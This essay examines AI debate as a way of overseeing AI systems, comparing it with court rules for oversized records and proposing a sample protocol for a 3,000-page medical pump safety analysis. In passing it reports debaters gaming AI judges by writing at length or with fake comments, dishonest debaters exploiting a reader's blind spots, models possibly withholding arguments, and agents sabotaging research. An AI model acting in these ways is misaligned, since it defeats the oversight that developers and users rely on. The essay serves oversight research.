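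A model can also search a document for itself instead of reading all of it or relying on a fixed three pages. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, put long inputs in files and let two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, open parts of them as needed. The tasks included questions about sets of financial reports and legal cases. Searching cost far less than reading the whole input at once and matched or improved accuracy on almost every test, with a loss of 0.4 percentage points at worst. In VELD-QA, the best searching system, using GPT-5.4, scored 77.9%, compared with 72.3% when the same model read everything.

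Selective reading works when a question depends on a small part of the material, as most of these questions did. In VELD-QA, the marked pages typically made up 1.7% of a document. Belcak and colleagues found that the amount their models read hardly grew with the length of the input, but they do not rule out tasks that require reading more of the input at once. Finding the one false step in a long argument may be such a task, because the step may not contain any word or number that a search would pick out.

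Nobody wrote the documents in these tests to mislead the AI reader. A dishonest debater could learn which kinds of table an AI reader misreads and put the important figure in one. The judge would also need a reason to trust the reader. If the reader were trustworthy and able to check the whole argument, the judge could skip the debate and ask it for the answer.

### What happens when the argument itself is long?

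In all of the debate experiments, the judge could read everything the debaters said. Khan's debates ran to at most 900 words, Carro's ran to about 600, and the critiques in DeepMind's training ran to 150. The hidden stories were longer, but a person could read one in about half an hour. Both debaters could read the whole story, and neither could add to it.

Unlike the short stories in these experiments, an argument of thousands of pages is written by the debater, who can make it longer and can choose steps that the opponent cannot check. By splitting claims into subclaims, Barnes came up with an argument whose flaw she could not find. None of these experiments had debaters do this at the scale of thousands of pages. An opponent who has read a whole short story will usually know where the contradicting sentence is. The 84% and 88% scores are therefore weak evidence about debates in which the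 opponent cannot find the flaw either.

A few experiments have compared debates of different lengths, but only over a narrow range. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judges were equally accurate after one turn of debate and after two. Elasky and colleagues' finding about rebuttals is similar. These comparisons changed the number of speeches, so they do not isolate the effect of making one argument longer.

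There is better evidence that AI judges favour long answers. Khan and colleagues capped the length of debates partly for this reason, and the runaway critic in the DeepMind experiment shows what can happen without a cap. But the DeepMind result came from preliminary runs, and the team did not report how the judge's error rate changed with each additional hundred words.

No published experiment seems to have kept a claim and its flaw the same while varying the argument's length from short enough for the judge to read to too long for anyone to read. Such an experiment would need to tell the opponent about the flaw in some runs and make it search for the flaw in others. Otherwise, a wrong verdict could come from either the judge's overload or the opponent's failure to find the flaw.

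## Which court safeguards would work in an AI debate?

A forum post comparing AI debate with evidence law argues that debate researchers should borrow from courts, where two sides argue over high stakes before human decision-makers, under detailed rules about what they may say. The US rules of evidence admit relevant evidence by default, and many of the exceptions exist because people weigh certain kinds of evidence badly. For example, a prosecutor generally can't use a defendant's bad character to prove he committed a particular crime. The post suggests training debaters not to make arguments of this kind, or having a mediator remove them before the judge sees them.

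A commenter asked why court rules should have evolved to find the truth rather than to serve the legal system's other needs. The people who wrote the rules could also have been wrong about which evidence misleads. The post's author replied that the rules of evidence are mostly designed to find the truth, because other rules serve the legal system's other goals. Deadlines for bringing a lawsuit, for instance, give people finality. A few evidence rules deliberately keep out evidence that would help find the truth, such as the rule that protects a client's messages to a lawyer, but courts interpret them narrowly.

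This answer is fair for the rules of evidence but weaker for the rules about oversized records. Grady limited the MCI trial partly because he had 400 other cases. The Fifth Circuit rejected the averages in *Cimino* because the company had a right to a jury's decision on each plaintiff, however accurate the averages were. An AI debate doesn't need rules that exist to clear a judge's calendar or protect a constitutional right.

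Experiments can test whether the rules target the right evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read an AI-written debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used padding, jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring, which means using an early point to influence how people judge everything after it. These techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. None of the four had a statistically significant effect on its own. The study also included manipulated debates only if they had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. The result is a reason to protect human judges from such tactics, but it doesn't show which rule would protect them.

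A court safeguard is worth borrowing if it addresses a failure that AI debates also have, and if the conditions that make it work in court also hold for AI debaters. Nobody has tested most of these safeguards in a debate, so the assessments in this table are inferences from the court cases and debate research.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organising material and citing the page | Nobody finds the decisive item | An opponent who can check the page | Carries over |
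| Summaries with the originals open | Delay and cost | An opponent who can inspect the originals | Carries over |
| Length limits | Delay, and misjudged evidence | Sides that know which points matter | Carries over with changes |
| Agreed facts | Delay and cost | Sides that would notice a false fact | Carries over with changes |
| A master | Delay, and missed items | A losing side that can say what the master got wrong | Carries over with changes |
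| A neutral expert who proposes tests | Misjudged evidence | New evidence from outside the dispute | Carries over with changes |
| A neutral expert whose opinion decides | Misjudged evidence | Errors unrelated to the parties' errors | Does not carry over |
| Sampling a stable argument | Delay and cost | A draw that neither side controls | Carries over |
| Sampling to find one decisive flaw | Nobody finds the decisive item | Many flawed items | Does not carry over |
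| Penalties | Buried or false evidence | Something the offender can lose | Carries over with changes |

### Citations, summaries and length limits

Courts can enforce the duty to organise and cite with little effort. Grewal saw from the folders alone that the Ventures had broken Rule 34, and a judge at summary judgment can ignore evidence that nobody cited. But a party in court may be unable to afford to read what its opponent produces. Two AI debaters are often copies of one model with similar computing budgets, and either can go through thousands of pages quickly. A program can compare every quotation with its source, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment, and reject any factual claim without a citation. The duty should therefore work at least as well in a debate as in court for flaws that somebody can find.

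A citation only shows the judge where to look. The Gemini models in the VELD-QA tests often cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. The opponent therefore has to check whether the page supports the claim, and the judge should read the page if the debaters disagree.

Ignoring uncited evidence is harsh on a party whose lawyers overlook something, and Alito made a similar complaint in *Murthy*. Honest debaters overlook things too, as they did in Michael and colleagues' debates. But a debate can start again with a fresh copy of the debater, which may find the missing passage, so a strict rule should do less damage in an AI debate than in court.

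Rule 1006 summaries should work even better in a debate than in court, because an AI opponent can recalculate a total from all 40,000 invoices instead of checking a few hundred. The judge can usually rely on such a total if the opponent doesn't object. But the judge should treat an account of why a pump failed as argument, much as courts treat an illustrative aid.

Debate researchers have already used length limits. *AI safety via debate* restricted the debaters to short statements, and Kenton and colleagues needed a word limit to stop their critic from winning by length alone. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, verbosity had the largest estimated effect of the four techniques, about 11 points, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Stronger AI judges seem to need less protection from verbosity. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested judges with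 meaningless padding, and a measure of verbosity bias fell from 0.55 for a small model to about 0.13 for much stronger ones.

Limits work in court partly because each side knows which of its witnesses matter most, and an AI debater should be able to identify its most important arguments too. In a debate, the limit should apply to what the judge reads, since debaters can write more for each other without harm. In the simplest protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse, a debater can write out a billion steps while the judge reads 33 bits. The limit should also depend on what each side has to explain, which is why Grady asked for the witness lists first.

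### Facts that both debaters accept

Agreed facts save time in court, and they are fairly safe because a party rarely admits something that is both false and harmful to its case. It has a reason to object, and it often has its own witnesses and documents to support the objection. Debaters in a zero-sum game have the same reason to object, but two copies of one model learned from the same data, so each will often miss the other's mistakes.

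In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims will get past both models. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, about 2.9% will, nearly six times as many.

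Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five sets of claims. In their written answers, two models both accepted about 13% of the false claims on average. Up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. These models judged claims in isolation and gained nothing by objecting, so debaters may catch more false claims.

Pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors in a study by Gorbett and colleagues, who read the models' verdicts from their internal activations. Mixing families lowered the correlation between their verdicts from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly.

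One of their checks can find shared errors without an answer key. A program prompts both models to answer whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they certainly share an error. The check misses a shared error if both answer only that 61 is larger, because those answers are consistent.

The elusion test that lawyers use in discovery suggests a more general check, in which a person could read a random sample of the facts that neither debater contested. With this check, agreed facts seem safe enough to use in a debate, as long as no single one can decide the outcome.

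### An AI master and a neutral model

An intermediate AI judge could act like a court's special master, reading the whole argument, proposing findings and sending the human judge only those that a debater contests. This relies on the debaters noticing the AI judge's mistakes, which they can usually do unless a flaw is hidden from both of them.

Debaters can also practise against an AI master thousands of times, which no lawyer can do with a human master. In Kenton and colleagues' training, the solver learned to fool its AI judge with fake comments when it had no critic. A master also can't rely on debate to correct its mistakes, because Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate made some weaker models less accurate.

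The human judge may also adopt the master's findings without checking them. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, some AI judges summarised the critic's claims as testimony instead of checking them. The federal judges who almost never rejected a master's findings may have had a similar habit. The human judge should probably read the disputed page before reading the master's findings about it, and should also review a few uncontested findings chosen at random.

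*LegalHalluLens* (2026) describes a contract-review system that already has roles much like these. Software extracts a clause from a contract, one AI agent challenges the extraction, and another defends it using only exact quotations. They argue for at most two rounds. If they still disagree, an arbiter keeps the original extraction unless the evidence against it is strong. Another agent searches the contract independently, and a judge reads everything and decides.

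The arbiter's default is reasonable for a contract clause, but in a safety review it would let a false claim of safety stand whenever the challenger ran out of time. The burden of proof should fall on the debater who claims safety, so that an unresolved dispute counts against that debater.

A neutral expert is useful in court because the expert's mistakes are unlikely to match those of either side. A third AI model may share the debaters' mistakes even if it gains nothing from either side winning. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel of n AI judges is worth when their errors have an average correlation of ρ:

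n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The errors of the ten judges on the main panel had a correlation of 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, and they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

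Similarly, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so this problem could get worse.

Adding weaker models to a panel makes it more varied. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller models to a panel of six leading ones, its worth rose from 1.9 judges to 3.8. Its majority vote was then right 91.5% of the time. That was slightly better than the six leading models alone, but worse than the three models from different companies, which were right 93.3% of the time.

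A third model's opinion should therefore not settle a debate, especially since American judges followed the expert they had appointed in 51 of 58 cases. More usefully, the expert in the school case recommended tests of the site. A third model could likewise pick the experiment most likely to prove both debaters wrong. It may still overlook the right experiment, but the result of the one it picks would not depend on what any model believed.

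### Sampling and penalties

Courts accept a sample more readily as an estimate of a total than as proof about every member of a group. A similar distinction applies in debate, where the random checks in Li and colleagues' protocol suit a stable argument but would almost always miss a single decisive flaw.

The sampling cases also suggest that neither debater should be able to influence which subclaims are drawn for checking or change the list afterwards. People left the *Duran* sample after the judge had drawn it, which may have biased what remained. The debaters should also settle how the subclaims combine before anyone checks them. Otherwise, a debater who had claimed 20 sound tests could respond to five failures by claiming that only 15 were needed. Li and colleagues require the rule to be settled in advance and want it to be simple enough for a person to verify.

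Penalties work in court because people fear losing money, a case or a licence to practise. An AI model may not fear anything, but lowering its reward during training changes its behaviour directly. Kenton and colleagues enforced their word limit by reducing a debater's reward in proportion to how far it went over. If a debater did not use the required format for its reasoning, they replaced its whole reward with −1. Under Li and colleagues' protocol, a debater loses by default if its argument is too sensitive to mistakes.

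None of these penalties requires proof of intent. The rulings in *Murphy* and the Enron case depended partly on whether lawyers had acted in bad faith, while a program only has to count words. But these penalties work only for conduct that a program can measure. A debater that loses reward for false quotations may learn to mislead with accurate ones. After training ends, a default loss still protects the judge in that debate, but it no longer trains the debater.

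### Where the comparison with courts fails

The rules against document dumps depend on someone knowing where the evidence is. The pump maker knows about its engineer's email, and Sullivan's order in *Saffarinia* covered only helpful evidence that the prosecutors already knew of. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater knows which step is false, so neither could obey an order to point it out. A penalty for failing to do so would punish an honest opponent who correctly says the argument is wrong.

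Enron's open file seems only a partial match for the false claim about RSA-2048. Nobody had read the whole file, but enough reading would have turned up whatever was in it, and the same isn't true of the flaw in the RSA-2048 argument. The burden of proof is the court rule that helps most here, because it lets the judge reject a long, fragile argument without finding the flaw.

Debates also have some advantages over trials. Researchers can restore an AI model to a saved state and question it again, while a court cannot make witnesses forget their earlier testimony. Barnes and colleagues used this idea for cross-examination. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) build a whole protocol on it in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, and hope the protocol could help train a model to identify which laws a company has broken from hundreds of pages of records.

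In one protocol, a single AI system carries out a long calculation that depends on many human judgments, and commits to an answer for each. The checker asks about one part, then restores the system to its saved state and asks about another. The system never sees the other questions, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit them. The checker then compares a few of the committed answers with real judgments. In a test where an image classifier stood in for the human judge, about 76 judgments were enough to check calculations that used up to 67 million.

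Unlike debate, this protocol does not need an honest opponent, which is a considerable advantage. But it works only if a small share of wrong judgments would not change the result, so it does not help with fragile arguments. It also fails if the system can store information somewhere that the checker does not restore to its earlier state.

An AI debate can require much stronger proof than a civil court does. Courts owe each party a fair decision, which is why Wal-Mart was entitled to defend itself against each woman's claim. If an honest debater loses an AI debate because its argument was too fragile, the user loses a useful answer, but nobody suffers an injustice. Elasky and colleagues add that accepting a wrong solution during training reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

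The number of wrong verdicts a developer can tolerate depends on what the AI system does after training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes a hypothetical AI research agent that works for about 12 hours in an offline data centre and then sends out something like a research paper. The developer resets the data centre after each run and keeps training the agent through debate while using it. Sabotaging the research would supposedly take several bad actions in a single run, and the training is meant to keep bad actions too rare for that, so a few mistakes are acceptable.

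The finished paper gets a stricter check, in which a version of the model debates it several times and the developer uses it only if it passes every time. Suppose a sound paper has a 99% chance of passing each debate and a false one has a 30% chance. If the debates are independent, the sound paper passes ten in a row about 90% of the time, and the false one about six times in a million. But if the false paper relies on a mistake that the judges always make, it passes all ten.

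The safety case sketch allows for this difference by treating only the judges' systematic errors as a problem, since random ones should average out over training. It suggests letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased, which is similar to the proposal in the evidence-law post.

Training can make a systematic error worse. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a doubt shared by AI judges became outright refusal in a model trained on their verdicts. Using a jury of AI judges did not remove the error.

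The safety case sketch acknowledges other gaps. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a model is not holding back winning arguments during training. The sketch also does not cover settings where a few mistakes could do great harm, so it offers little support for using debate alone to approve a medical device.

### A 3,000-page safety analysis

Suppose the pump maker has an AI system write a safety analysis of its next pump. The analysis covers 20 hazards, such as a blocked tube or a dead battery, and concludes that the pump is safe. Its 3,000 pages consist of 400 two-page test reports and 2,200 pages of calculations, data and argument. Reading them all would take 50 hours at a minute a page, and the judge is an engineer who has two days.

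The following protocol combines the safeguards that seem to carry over. It is a thought experiment with invented numbers, and nobody has tried it.

1. The AI system that wrote the analysis acts as the first debater. It lists the hazards and cites a page for each of its 5,000 factual statements. For each hazard, it reports 20 passed tests and says that 15 sound ones would be enough. A program checks the quotations. The engineer reads the list and decides whether 15 is a reasonable number, and the opponent can add hazards that are missing.
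2. Several fresh copies of the opponent go through the factual statements separately. They contest 30 between them, and the other 4,970 count as agreed. The engineer checks 300 of the agreed statements, chosen at random, against the pages they cite.
3. An AI master proposes a finding on each contested statement, and one side or the other objects to 12 of the findings. For each of these, the engineer reads an exchange of at most 150 words a side and the page in dispute.
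4. A program rejects the argument about any hazard that is too sensitive to mistakes. The engineer then reads seven test reports on each remaining hazard, chosen at random.
5. A third model picks three tests for an outside laboratory to repeat, and the engineer reads the results.

If every hazard gets past the sensitivity check, the reading comes to about a fifth of the analysis:

| What the engineer reads | Pages |
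|---|---|
| List of hazards and the number of tests each needs | 5 |
| 300 agreed statements, with the cited pages | 300 |
| 12 objections to the master's findings | 24 |
| Seven test reports for each of 20 hazards | 280 |
| Results of three repeated tests | 6 |
| Total | 615 |

That takes a little over ten hours at a minute a page, and careful checking would take longer. The engineer has to consider every hazard, because a single uncontrolled one makes the pump unsafe and a random sample would probably miss it.

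Sampling works well within each hazard. If fewer than 15 of the 20 tests are sound, at least six of the reports must be wrong, and a random sample of seven different reports will include a wrong one about 96% of the time. If the engineer finds a wrong report, it makes sense to read all 20 for that hazard, because one mistake does not show that the other tests are bad.

If the first debater had reported only 15 tests, a single wrong report would overturn its claim, and seven draws would miss that report more than half the time. The program would therefore send the hazard back for more tests. It would also send back a long chain of judgments in which every step has to be right, whether the chain was honest or obfuscated. Calculations that a computer can rerun are an exception, because a program can check every step.

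The agreed statements are less reliable. Even if all 300 in the sample are correct, up to about 1% of the rest, or around 50 statements, could be wrong. Suppose one of these wrong statements concerns a pressure sensor that the maker used in all 20 blocked-tube tests. The sensor's calibration certificate gives a correction for its readings, but both debaters misread the units. The corrected pressures therefore look safe when the real ones were dangerous.

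The protocol would probably miss this. Each of the 20 reports looks sound on its own, and the argument seems stable because 20 independent tests appear to support it. Neither debater contests the statement about the certificate, so the master never sends it to the engineer. Fresh copies of the opponent are likely to misread it in the same way. The engineer's sample of 300 has a 6% chance of including it.

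Repeating the test with a different sensor would expose the problem, but the laboratory repeats tests for only three hazards. If the third model chose those hazards at random, they would include blocked tubes 15% of the time. Together, the two checks would catch the flaw in about one case in five, assuming the engineer read the certificate correctly.

The protocol could also require the first debater to list every instrument and data source that several tests share, and require the engineer to check each one. That would probably have caught the sensor, though it would have meant more reading. It would not help with a shared assumption that neither debater recognised as an assumption, such as the belief that nurses always hear the pump's alarm.
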